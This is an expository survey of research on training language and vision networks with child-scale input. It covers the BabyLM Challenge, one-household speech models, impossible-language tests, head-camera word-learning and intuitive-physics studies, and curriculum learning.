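The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train language models on little text. Its organisers set a limit of 100 million words, rounded up from an estimate of how many a child has heard by age 12. A smaller track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

The organisers also tried to make the text resemble what children hear. In the first edition (2023), about 56% of the corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources made for children or suitable for them. But only 5% was speech addressed to children, because the organisers could find fewer than ten million words of it transcribed. Film subtitles made up 31%, and the corpus included Wikipedia, so the mixture is closer to an older child's input than to a baby's.

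One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Other tests measure how well a model does on language-understanding tasks after further training, or which generalisation it makes when its examples fit several.

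In the first edition, the Strict track allowed 100 million words from the official corpus, and the Strict-Small track allowed 10 million. A Loose track kept the 100-million-word limit but let teams add other material, such as music or images. The best models used LTG-BERT, a network that learns by filling in hidden words and was designed for small amounts of data. They outscored Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words. The winner of the Loose track trained on continuous stretches from one source at a time and changed the order of the sources in each pass.

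The win over Llama 2 is good evidence that much of the data gap comes from how engineers usually build and train models, not from anything only children can do. But the comparison covers a fixed set of tests, which measure a small part of what Llama 2 can do. The 2023 rules also didn't count repetition, so a team could train on the same text as many times as its computers allowed.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe a new limit on how much text models could process during training. Counting repeats, Strict-Small models could process at most 100 million words and models in the other tracks at most a billion, which allowed ten passes through a training set of the maximum size. The organisers had noticed that more passes improved scores in 2024, which favoured teams with more computing power. They also considered dozens or hundreds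 of repetitions implausible for a child. Teams also had to submit versions of their models saved during training, so that researchers could compare a model's progress with a child's.

The third edition had a track for text with images, which remained difficult, and a new Interaction track, which let a model learn from a larger teacher model as well as from a fixed text. The teacher could correct the learner's output, grade it or write new material in response, but the learner could not have access to the teacher's internal states or word probabilities. The learner could receive at most 100 million words from outside and produce at most 100 million of its own. In the organisers' example, the learner continued a passage and the teacher revised the continuation for grammar, coherence and relevance. The learner was then trained on the revised passage and trained to prefer it to its first attempt.

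Some interactive entries beat the organisers' baselines, but scores were generally higher in the Strict track. The teachers had also learned from far more words than any parent has heard. A learner that does well with such a teacher may have received some of what the teacher learned in condensed form, even if the learner stays within its own word limit.

The winners in 2025 included a diffusion model, which generates text by repeatedly refining a corrupted version; a model that sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks; and an interactive model trained by reinforcement learning. Curriculum learning, in which a model trains on material in a planned order, was the most popular approach but seldom among the best. Warstadt and colleagues had also described the 2023 curriculum entries as "largely unsuccessful", though some showed modest gains.

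Models trained on this little text also can't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, an ability that has made large models useful. The organisers found this when they tried to replace some of the additional training for tests with prompts. Earlier research suggests that the circuits for learning from examples in a prompt develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A 12-year-old, who has heard a small fraction of that, can often learn a new game from one or two demonstrations.

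*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a multilingual track for the competition's fourth edition, in 2026. The track covers English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), one team's report on its work in the Strict-Small track. The added languages matter for the argument about innate grammar because a child can learn any of the three equally well, whereas engineers have refined most network designs on English.

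### One home's speech, day by day

BabyLM models can train on the same sentence more than once, and they learn from text, so they never have to identify a word by ear. A project at Princeton came closer to a child's circumstances. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes recordings from 15 American homes with 17 infants. Cameras and microphones ran for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days, producing about 1.18 million hours of raw recordings.

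Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, used recordings of eight of the children to train one network per child. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026, and *Science* had published it by early November, as Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*. The preprint reports 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech per child, containing about 6 to 27 million words.

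Each network started with random weights and had two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder received speech with most of it masked and learned to sort every 20 milliseconds of sound into one of 512 categories. The decoder learned to predict the next category from the preceding ones. When it could reliably predict a sequence, the program added that sequence to the network's dictionary. The network received no information about where words begin or which sounds English uses.

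The network received the family's speech day by day, in the order they had spoken it, starting at a simulated age of two months. Each simulated day contained two hours of speech at first and eight hours from 14 months on. After each day, the program replayed speech from earlier days and was more likely to choose recent ones. This imitates how sleeping brains reactivate recent experience, which researchers think helps make memories last.

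Replay was essential, because a network that went through the child's recordings only once failed to learn effectively. Five exposures to each day's worth of speech were still too few, and the network needed about 25 to 30. The child, given the pseudonym Coral, heard an estimated ten million words a year, so at 25 exposures the network processed the equivalent of 250 million words a year.

With enough replay, the networks learned to distinguish 36 to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds in about 12 to 15 months. Coral's network eventually learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist that parents use to report which words their child knows, and thousands of other words. How many words it learned depended heavily on the amount of speech it received. With 30% of each day's recordings, it learned only 80 of the checklist words, and with 10% it learned none.

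The networks also seemed to learn at the same pace as the children. The children understood half of the checklist by ages ranging from about 12 to 22 months, and the networks did so at similar ages. Across nine points between 10% and 90% of the checklist, the ages differed by an average of 22 days.

Much of that agreement comes from tuning. For each child, the researchers chose the amount of replay that best matched the child's own vocabulary growth. They set the update rate so that the network would have made about 100,000 updates by the age when the child understood 50 words. They also timed the decoder's learning to the age when the child knew about half the checklist, which is the same milestone they then compared. The steepness of the curves matched only partly, because the networks started later and then learned faster. A stronger test would be to choose the settings using other children's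 data, then predict a new child's progress from her recordings alone.

The comparison also uses two meanings of "learned". A parent marks a word when the child seems to understand it. The network gets credit when it confidently predicts nearly all of the word's sound on at least 15 occasions, and it can do that for "spoon" without any connection between the sound and a spoon. (Networks that learn from video as well can make that connection, at least for some words.)

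The sound was also simpler than in a real home. Because the original recordings were noisy, software transcribed them and a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in eight female voices, one of them resembling the mother's. The recordings yielded between 3 and 7.5 hours of good speech a day, but the simulated day grew to eight hours. For three children, the recordings therefore filled only about 14 to 20 months of simulated time. Microphones at home miss what a child hears elsewhere, so eight hours may not be far wrong for some children, but the results depend strongly on this assumption.

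Even with these qualifications, the study is good evidence that a network can find speech sounds and word forms in one household's speech without prior knowledge of English. It doesn't test grammar, and it leaves open how children manage with what they hear. Raviv and colleagues cite evidence that sleep helps infants retain and generalise new words, but this doesn't show that sleep gives a baby anything like 24 more exposures to each day's speech. By the standards of the third BabyLM Challenge, 25 exposures would be implausibly many. If babies need fewer, they must learn more from each one, and some of the innate structure would then be in how they learn and remember.

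### Languages that nobody speaks

A learner can acquire English and still differ greatly from a child in which other languages it could learn. No known language forms questions by reversing all the words or places a verb's grammatical marker four words after the verb, and many linguists think a child couldn't learn such a language in the normal way. In a 2023 essay for *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed that programs like ChatGPT can learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well. If so, we could learn very little from such programs about why human languages are the way they are.

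In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim. They trained a small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on each of several altered versions of the BabyLM corpus. In some versions they shuffled the words of every sentence, and in others they reversed part of each one. In a subtler version, they removed the ending from verbs like "walks" and put a marker four words later, as in "She walk the old brown dog S every morning". In the comparison language, the marker came directly after the verb.

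GPT-2 learned ordinary English most efficiently. It did only slightly worse with the counting rule and worst with random shuffles. Kallini and colleagues took the results as evidence against the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the most important comparison was unfair. The marker in the comparison language is always next to its verb, so GPT-2 may simply be better at connecting things that are close together. A test for a human-like preference would need to compare the counting rule with a rule that also places the marker away from the verb but uses phrases to decide where it goes, for instance after the whole phrase "the old brown dog".

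Tests on more languages have also produced weaker or conflicting results. *Anything Goes?* (2025), by Xiulin Yang and colleagues, covered 12 languages from four families. GPT-2 largely distinguished real languages from their impossible versions, but it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Imry Ziv and colleagues tested a wider range of languages and alterations. In most cases, GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions equally easily, and no measure they took from its learning curves systematically separated the two groups. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell argued the same year that the impossible languages networks do struggle with are just more complex or more random.

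On this evidence, Chomsky and his co-authors were wrong to say that language models learn everything equally well, but GPT-2's preferences are too weak to explain which languages exist. Kallini and Christopher Potts have since proposed using the tests to guide changes to the models' architecture until they distinguish possible from impossible languages more clearly. Such a model would be a better candidate for a theory of human learning, although engineers would have built in the bias deliberately.

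The evidence about humans also has a weakness, because nobody has raised a child on an impossible language. Researchers instead infer impossibility mainly from the languages that exist. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, German-speaking adults learned real rules of Italian or Japanese along with invented rules that no language follows. They could learn both, but activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, increased with their skill only for the real rules. This suggests that people treat the two kinds of rule differently, but not that they are unable to learn the invented ones.

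Existing languages may also lack certain rules for reasons other than an innate grammar. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in *Language as Shaped by the Brain* (2008) that languages evolve to suit the people who learn them. A rule that puts a heavy load on memory would tend to disappear within a few generations, even if nothing about the brain had evolved for language. A nativist can accept this and still ask why children can learn the remaining rules from so few examples.

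### How much grammar has to be inborn

If a network without inborn grammar mastered English questions from a child's input, that would show the input is rich enough for some learner of that type. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus would then lose its main premise for the rule for forming questions. Children might still learn the rule differently. An inborn preference for phrases could help them reach the same result sooner, just as chicks may have inborn knowledge of objects that Wood's networks did not need.

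Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued in 2022 that a network's successes tell us more than its failures, as long as it has no advantage that a child lacks. A network that fails when learning from text could be missing grammar, but it could also be missing a speaker's tone of voice, the things people are talking about, or a wish to be understood. Yedetore's networks had only transcripts, so their preference for the wrong rule is evidence that the learner needs a stronger bias or richer input, but it doesn't show which. McCoy and Griffiths's meta-learned network had a stronger bias and still gained little on ordinary English.

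To find out how children learn, researchers have to compare the mistakes that networks and children make and the order in which they learn, as well as their final scores. Networks and children differ more in their mistakes and order of learning than in their scores. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen (2022) found that a word's frequency has a much larger effect on when language models learn it than on when children do. They also found that word length and the concreteness of a word's meaning affect the two differently. Warstadt and colleagues report that in Julius Steuer and colleagues' entry to the first BabyLM Challenge, higher benchmark scores did not come with better predictions of how people process language.

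Perhaps the best evidence for a human bias comes from children whose input was full of errors. Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport studied Simon, a deaf boy who learned American Sign Language almost entirely from his parents. They had learned it late and used some of its verb forms correctly only about 70% of the time. By age seven, Simon got nearly 90% right. A language model trained on his parents' signing would learn to predict their errors about as often as they made them. A programmer could make its output more regular by having it always choose the most likely form, but Simon made the language more regular without anyone telling him to. The bias towards regular rules clearly came from him, but it could apply to far more than grammar.

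## Learning to see and name things from a child's-eye video

The networks that learned from one household's speech could predict the sound of "spoon", but they had never seen a spoon. To know what the word refers to, a learner has to connect the sound with the sight of a spoon, and see the spoon as one thing, separate from the bowl and the table. Some families have put small cameras on their children's heads, so researchers can test how much of this a network learns from a child's experience.

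### What the head cameras record

Most of the early experiments used SAYCam, a video collection that follows three children, known as S, A and Y, from about 6 to 32 months of age. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), each family recorded about two hours a week, ideally one hour at a fixed time and one at a random time. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) lists 221 hours for S, 141 for A and 137 for Y. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) notes that most of the speech comes from caregivers giving simple instructions and descriptions.

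BabyView is newer and larger. Aw and colleagues count 868 hours from 34 children in its first 2025 release, including about 100 hours from a preschool. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) reports that BabyView's camera records clearer sound and has a taller field of view, so it is more likely to capture what someone is talking about. Even with the clearer sound, the transcription software made about 35 errors per 100 words.

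These recordings are very different from the picture collections that vision networks usually learn from. CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with text, learned from 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. Someone usually took such a picture on purpose, and the text usually relates to it. A child's camera swings about, so many frames are blurred or show only part of an object. It films the same few rooms for months, and the adults nearby may be talking about things it doesn't show.

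### Words from 61 hours of one childhood

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of recordings of S, made when the child was between 6 and 25 months old. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and supplied 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, which contained about 225,000 words. A child who hears two to seven million words a year would hear that many in 12 days to six weeks. Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that this was the first time anyone had shown that an AI model can learn words from a single child's experience.

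One part of the network turns a frame into a list of numbers. Another part does the same for an utterance by averaging the lists for its words, so word order doesn't affect the result. Contrastive training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less similar when they don't.

Vong and Lake (2025) give the formula for the loss in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*. It works like the one Wood's laboratory used to teach networks that successive views belong together, except that it pairs each frame with an utterance instead of the next images. The program calculates the loss from frames to utterances and from utterances to frames, then averages the two.

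When someone says "throw the ball" while a ball is in view, nobody tells the network which word names the ball. But across many pairs of pictures and utterances, "ball" coincides with balls more often than "throw" or "the" does, so training gradually moves the numbers representing "ball" towards those representing pictures of balls.

The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures and having it choose the picture that matched the word. Guessing would score 25%. One test covered 22 kinds of thing and used frames from the child's videos. The other covered 64 kinds and showed single objects on a white background.

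| Network | Child's own videos | White backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained vision part | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled frames | 81.6% | 90.7% |

A version trained on the same pictures and words with the pairings shuffled scored close to chance, so the network must have learned from which words and pictures occurred together. The network came close to CLIP on the child's own videos partly because those frames are hard for CLIP too. It was far behind on pictures of objects against white backgrounds, which are easy for CLIP. It still did better than chance on 58 of the 64 kinds of object, even though some of their names had occurred only three times in training.

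The network did badly on "hand" because it had linked the word with sand. Vong and colleagues found that people in the recordings mainly talked about hands while the child was playing with sand. A child has other ways to avoid this mistake, such as watching someone hold up a hand or using their own hands.

Some psychologists argue that children need strong built-in assumptions to learn words, for instance that different words have different meanings. Vong and colleagues show that a learner can begin to learn words without them, though children may still have them. The network had some help that babies don't get, because transcripts separate the words and it went through the recordings many times. The child also helped by choosing what to look at.

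The result from one child might not hold for others, and the frames in the first test came from the same set of videos as the training data. Vong and Lake addressed both problems by automatically transcribing all of SAYCam. A network trained on other videos of S scored 57.1% on the original test, compared with 56.9% for one trained on automatic transcripts of the original videos, so the network hadn't just memorised particular scenes. Training on about three and a half times as much data as in the original study raised the score only to 63.2%.

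They then trained separate networks on each child and tested them on 41 kinds of thing from that child's videos. The best networks scored 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A. Vong and Lake watched some of A's videos and suspect the score was lower because the parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. The method therefore works for more than one child, but each network was tested only on images from its own child's surroundings. The low score on white backgrounds is still the better guide to how well the networks can match words to objects from elsewhere.

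### How often people talk about what the child can see

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, measured the problem seen with A's parents across much larger collections. They used CLIP to score how similar each utterance was to the frame recorded at the same time, then shuffled the utterances and scored them again. If people mostly talk about what the child can see, the real pairs should score much higher than the shuffled ones.

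Their measure of alignment is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P, the distribution of scores for real pairs, and Q, the distribution for shuffled pairs. It equals H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The alignment scale is easier to understand in a simplified case where every score is either high or low. If 99% of real pairs and 1% of shuffled pairs scored high, the alignment would be 0.92, about the value Lin and colleagues found for pictures with captions. Infant video had an alignment of 0.012, which in the simplified case would mean that 56.5% of real pairs and 43.5% of shuffled pairs scored high.

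They then trained two kinds of network on each collection, using similar numbers of pictures and utterances. The contrastive network resembles the one that learned from S, but it also continues to train on pictures alone and text alone. The generative network learns to write captions. The test has about 3,700 questions, and guessing would score 50%. The test words come from each network's own training data and range from common to rare.

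| Training data | Alignment | Contrastive network | Generative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView (infant head cameras) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D (adult wearable cameras) | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Pictures with captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

On BabyView, the contrastive network scored 53.4% on single words and 53.8% on grammar. The generative one scored 51.2% and 49.7%. An off-the-shelf version of CLIP scored 78.8% overall.

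These results look much worse than those of Vong and colleagues, but a test with two choices is hard to compare with a test with four. We can compare them by measuring how far each network got from chance towards a perfect score. The network trained on video from S got 49% of the way on the child's own videos and 13% on white backgrounds, while the contrastive network trained on BabyView got 7%. The results therefore agree better than they seem to, since both networks did poorly on pictures from outside the homes in their training video. BabyView also mixes video from many homes. Lin and colleagues count 863 hours from 31 children, or about 28 hours each, so their network was trained on less video from any one home than the network trained on S.

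They conclude that current methods depend on the close match between pictures and text in curated data. To test this, they shuffled some of the captions. The contrastive network's score fell from 66.5% to 65.9% with a quarter of the captions mismatched, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three-quarters and 48.8% with all of them. The match clearly matters, but this kind of training can still work with many mismatched captions as long as the others are good. The network even did better with three-quarters of the captions wrong than with instructional videos. Something besides mismatched pairs, perhaps blurred frames or the way people speak, may therefore also make video hard to learn from.

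The alignment figure is uncertain. CLIP learned from web pictures and may miss a real match in a blurred frame, and transcription errors could also make the alignment look worse than it is. Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement with a network built for video, which gave 0.059 for BabyView and 0.969 for the captions. The figure for infants therefore depends on the method, but the gap is large with both methods.

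Learning from sight and speech together also didn't improve the network's knowledge of language. After the combined training on BabyView, the text part of the contrastive network scored 71.4% on language-only tests, down from 72.4% before. Many developmental psychologists expect seeing and hearing speech to help each other, and in children they may well.

Lin and colleagues think progress will require methods that match parts of a scene to parts of an utterance, and that connect speech with things seen earlier or about to appear. They also want networks to use gaze, pointing and the effects of actions. Their public challenge allows training only on BabyView data, even for the vision part, so that good results can't come from training on web data.

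### Predicting the next moment

Aw and colleagues left words out and asked whether a network could learn to see the physical world from the same recordings. They call their method the Zero-shot World Model. "Zero-shot" means that the network performs a task without any training or examples for that task. The training has three steps:

1. The program takes two frames from a video, between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart, and divides each into 1,024 square patches.
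2. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches from the second.
3. It predicts the rest of the second frame, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and the actual pixels.

The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the patches from the second frame mostly add information about what has moved. In a test on other videos, just ten patches reduced the network's error by 65% compared with no patches, and about a hundred reduced it by 90%.

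The researchers then get answers out of the trained network by making a small change to its input and comparing the new prediction with the old one:

- To measure motion, they add a white dot to the first frame and see where it appears in the predicted second frame. If a dot 100 pixels from the left edge reappears at 112, that point has moved 12 pixels to the right.
- To judge depth, they use simultaneous pictures from a left and a right camera as the two frames. Near things shift more between the two views, so a point that shifts by 12 pixels is closer than one that shifts by 3.
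- To find an object, they move one patch of it, say a patch of a cup, about 30 pixels in the second frame and keep the corners of the picture still. The network predicts a scene in which the rest of the cup has moved too. Whatever moved along with the patch counts as part of the cup.
- To test intuitive physics, they show the network where a hand will be in the second frame and let it predict what happens to the things on the table.

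The table gives results for the larger of their two networks, which has a billion parameters. The motion score is the percentage of points placed correctly, averaged over five error thresholds from 1 to 16 pixels. The object score is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | 868 hours of BabyView | About 7,000 hours of varied video | Another system |
|---|---|---|---|
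| Motion | 65.0% | 74.0% | 62.5% (DPFlow, trained with labels) |
| Which point is farther away | 89.3% | 96.1% | 100% (FoundationStereo, trained with labels) |
| Outlines of objects | 0.500 | 0.610 | 0.622 (SAM2, trained with labels) |
| Intuitive physics | 95% | 100% | 96% (V-JEPA 2, trained without labels) |

So a network with about three months of waking experience and no labels can come close to systems trained for a single task. It didn't need much repetition. The 868 hours of video contain about 94 million frames, and training used about 102 million pairs of frames, so each frame was the starting point of a pair about once on average. By comparison, the speech networks of Raviv and colleagues needed 25 to 30 exposures to each day's data.

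In a stricter test, Aw and colleagues trained the network on 132 hours from a single child between 9 and 30 months old. It did about as well on most tasks as the network trained on all the children. They also trained it in a single pass through these recordings in order of the child's age, shuffling ten-second clips only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. This is hard for most networks, because training on new material tends to overwrite what they learned from older material. The results were again similar. However, 132 hours contain only 14 million frames, so if this run was as long as the others, each frame must have appeared in about seven pairs, and the single pass still included repeated training on each moment.

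The physics test is the weakest part of the evidence. It uses 100 pairs of frames in which a hand moves one or two objects on a table, to test, for example, whether an object moves as a whole and whether pushing one object into another moves the second one. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true second frame than to the first, so a rough guess in the right direction can pass. On a finer scale, where 1 is a perfect match for the manipulated object, the network scored 0.93 for objects that move as a whole but only 0.74 when the lower of two stacked objects moved. The test also leaves out object permanence, which Baillargeon and her colleagues tested with the drawbridge. The network's input is only two frames, so it has no memory of an object that went behind a screen a few seconds earlier. Aw and colleagues argue that a permanence test would mix up physical reasoning with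 memory, which is a fair reason to test the two separately, but an infant needs both.

### Two routes to intuitive physics

Other researchers have tested machines on object permanence much as psychologists test infants. Infants look longer at an impossible event, and a network's prediction error can serve as a similar measure of surprise. The network passes if its error is larger when an object vanishes behind a screen than when it comes out the other side.

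*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022), by Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind, describes PLATO, a model built to represent a scene as separate objects. For each frame of a simple computer-generated video, PLATO receives a mask showing which pixels belong to which object. It gives each object its own code and uses the earlier behaviour of all the objects to predict how each code will change. After training on about 28 hours of video of ordinary events, PLATO had a larger prediction error for impossible events than for possible ones in all five categories of the test, which included objects disappearing and objects passing through each other. Similar networks without separate codes for objects did much worse.

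This result supports part of the core knowledge hypothesis. Dividing a scene into objects made it much easier to learn how objects behave, though PLATO still had to learn that behaviour. But the researchers gave PLATO perfect outlines of the objects, which a baby never gets, and its videos showed scenes far simpler than a kitchen.

V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, has no separate codes for objects. It learns from ordinary videos by predicting abstract descriptions of hidden parts instead of their pixels. The network learns to compute these descriptions as it learns to predict them. The descriptions can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

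In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed V-JEPA pairs of possible and impossible events. It picked out the impossible event in 98% of pairs on a test called IntPhys, which covers object permanence among other things. On two other tests it scored only 66% and 62%, where chance is 50%. Networks that predict pixels and language models that can take in video were closer to chance. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on about a week of unique video did better than chance. Garrido and colleagues take these results as a challenge to the idea that core knowledge has to be hardwired.

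V-JEPA's result is a serious challenge because the model succeeded without masks or object codes. But IntPhys was an easy test. In June 2025, Florian Bordes, Garrido and others released IntPhys 2, which uses more complex and realistic simulated scenes to test permanence, solidity, continuous movement and whether objects keep their properties. People answered almost perfectly, while most of the models tested scored close to 50%. High scores on the original IntPhys therefore didn't mean that a model had a general expectation that objects persist, as the chicks from the impossible world seemed to have.

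V-JEPA also wasn't trained on child's-eye video. Aw and colleagues trained its successor, V-JEPA 2, on the same 868 hours of BabyView as their own network, and it scored 37% on their physics test, compared with 96% for the standard version. They used the default settings, and better ones might have helped. They also had to test V-JEPA 2 differently because it doesn't produce pixels. Still, the large difference suggests that predicting abstract descriptions may need more varied video than children provide. Garrido and colleagues' poor results for pixel prediction may not apply to every method of that kind. Aw and colleagues' network predicts pixels and did well, though on a test without hidden objects.

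### Content, objective or missing input

A better training objective seems to account for much of the difference on motion, depth and outlines. Aw and colleagues compared versions of their smaller network that differed only in what was hidden during training. When both frames were 90% hidden, accuracy on depth fell from 94.2% to 71.8%. Results also depended on how they extracted answers from the network. The original network scored 87.2% when they matched patches by similarity instead of adding a dot. None of these versions started with knowledge of particular objects.

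Still, the researchers built in some assumptions. The procedure for finding an object assumes that the parts of an object move together, which is one of the principles that Spelke considers inborn. Aw and colleagues accept this, and suggest that evolution might have wired such procedures into the brain and that they are short enough to fit through the genomic bottleneck. In their view, the procedures are innate and the child learns the content. A nativist could answer that a brain with a built-in procedure for finding things that move together already has a rudimentary concept of an object, in which case the two positions are not very far apart.

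The case for innate content is still strongest for object permanence. None of these networks has acquired it from a child's recordings, and success on simple clips hasn't carried over to realistic ones. But the network that learned best from children's video has no memory beyond two frames, so its developers will have to give it a longer memory before anyone can tell whether it also needs innate knowledge of object permanence.

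For words, the missing ingredient could easily be something the camera doesn't record, such as how a spoon feels in the hand. The video also doesn't reliably show where the child is looking, and a parent's pointing finger may be out of frame. The amount of data is probably not the main reason for the near-chance scores, because Lin and colleagues' networks learned much more from a similar number of captions. A useful experiment would train the same network on the same recordings with and without a record of where the child and the adults were looking and pointing. If adding that record raised the score well above 53.6%, part of the problem would be in the input. But a child also has to be inclined to follow another person's gaze, and that inclination could be innate.

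## Whether the order of lessons matters

Networks that learn from a child's recordings usually receive them in shuffled order. The child had those experiences in sequence, while their eyesight and memory were improving. If that sequence helps children learn, shuffling removes something useful. However, in one of the head-camera studies, Aw and colleagues' network did about as well when it went through one child's video in order of the child's age as when the video was shuffled, which is evidence against a large effect.

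People use "developmental curriculum" for three different changes. A teacher can order the material, for instance by starting with short sentences. The learner can mature while the material stays the same, as a child does when its memory or eyesight improves. Or the learner can become harder to change with age, as happens when a critical period closes. Turing's experimenter would decide the order of lessons while teaching, but a schedule for how memory grows or flexibility declines would have to be part of the machine's starting state. Such a schedule is an example of what Elman and colleagues call innate timing.

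### Starting small

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) argued that a learner may be able to master some complex things only if it starts small. He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of a sentence. Along with each word, the network received a copy of the activity that the previous word had produced in its 70 hidden units. This copy was its only memory of the sentence so far.

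The sentences came from an artificial language with ten nouns and a dozen verbs. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, some verbs needed an object while others couldn't take one, and most nouns could have a relative clause attached, which could contain further clauses. In "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase", the network has to remember that "cats" is plural until it reaches "chase".

When Elman trained the network on the whole language from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. It sometimes made a main verb agree with a subject many words earlier but got the agreement wrong between two neighbouring words inside a clause.

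He then divided the training into five phases, each with 10,000 new sentences that the network went through five times. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from zero in the first phase to 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100%. This time the network learned the language and did well on sentences it hadn't seen. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.852 to the correct probabilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

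Elman pointed out that children don't get lessons like these. Adults simplify their speech a little, but children hear complicated sentences from the beginning. So he ran a second experiment with the full language and a limited memory. In the first phase, the program wiped the copied activity after every three or four words. The interval grew by one word per phase, and in the fifth phase the program stopped wiping it. The first phase took 12 passes instead of five, but the network ended up as good as the one trained on staged sentences.

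Both methods hide long-distance dependencies at first. The network learns to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural, then extends these categories to harder sentences. Because it learns through small changes to its weights, it can't jump to a very different solution. A good early solution therefore keeps it away from many bad ones.

The same inflexibility can make starting small disastrous if the early examples fit the wrong rule. Elman's example is a network that should answer 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the teacher withholds the case where both inputs are 1, the remaining cases also fit the rule "answer 1 when at least one input is 1". The network learns that rule and typically can't correct itself when the missing case is introduced later.

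### A benefit that others couldn't reproduce

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce the benefit of staged sentences and found the opposite. They used the same type of network and a nearly identical grammar, but most versions of their language also restricted meaning. For instance, only people could walk something, and it had to be a dog. Some networks began with simple sentences and moved in steps to a mixture with 75% complex ones, while others trained on that mixture from the start. Both groups made 26 passes in total. The researchers ran 20 networks in each condition, with six versions of the grammar. In this main experiment, staging never gave better results and gave worse results overall.

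The disadvantage of starting small grew as more relative clauses obeyed the restrictions on meaning, which made the language more like English. With these restrictions, the words of a clause give hints about the noun they describe. If the clause is "who walks the dog", the noun must be a person, and this helps the network keep track of the noun until the main verb arrives. Rohde and Plaut found a clear benefit from starting small only when they removed every dependency between main clauses and relative clauses, including agreement, and trained only on complex sentences. Starting small then reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.064.

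Restrictions on meaning can't explain the whole disagreement, because starting small also hindered learning in the version without them, which was closest to Elman's. The training settings differed too. Elman's weights started between −0.001 and 0.001, while Rohde and Plaut's started between −1 and 1. With weights as small as Elman's, the hidden units respond almost identically to every word, so at first they carry almost no information about earlier words. When Rohde and Plaut used settings similar to his, the error was about 20 times as high as with their own. This may be why Elman's network failed on the full language. It doesn't explain why the network succeeded with staging, because even with these settings, starting with the full language led to a lower error (0.088) than staging the sentences (0.107).

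Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, reported that a limited memory was unnecessary too, and that both restrictions hindered learning as the language became more like English. They think special lessons are unnecessary because a recurrent network learns short-range patterns first anyway, then longer ones. Their evidence is stronger than Elman's on whether networks need to start small to learn language. It's less decisive about children, whose limited memory may help in ways such a simple network can't capture.

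### Difficulty scores and pacing

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the general method its name, curriculum learning, in 2009. Training begins with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones until the learner is working with all of them. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, describe the usual way to specify such a curriculum:

- A scoring function s(x) gives each example x a number for its difficulty.
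- A pacing function g(t) gives the number of examples in use at time t. The learner trains on random draws from the g(t) easiest examples.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 pictures, and training lasts for 100 epochs, or passes through the set. A pacing function could start with the easiest 20% and grow steadily to the full set at epoch 80, so that g(t) = 10,000 + 500t until then. At epoch 40, the learner would draw from the 30,000 easiest pictures.

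If starting with easy pictures and gradually adding harder ones works better than ordinary training, the reason could be the order or simply the growing number of pictures. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, separated the two with controls that added the hardest pictures first or added pictures in random order.

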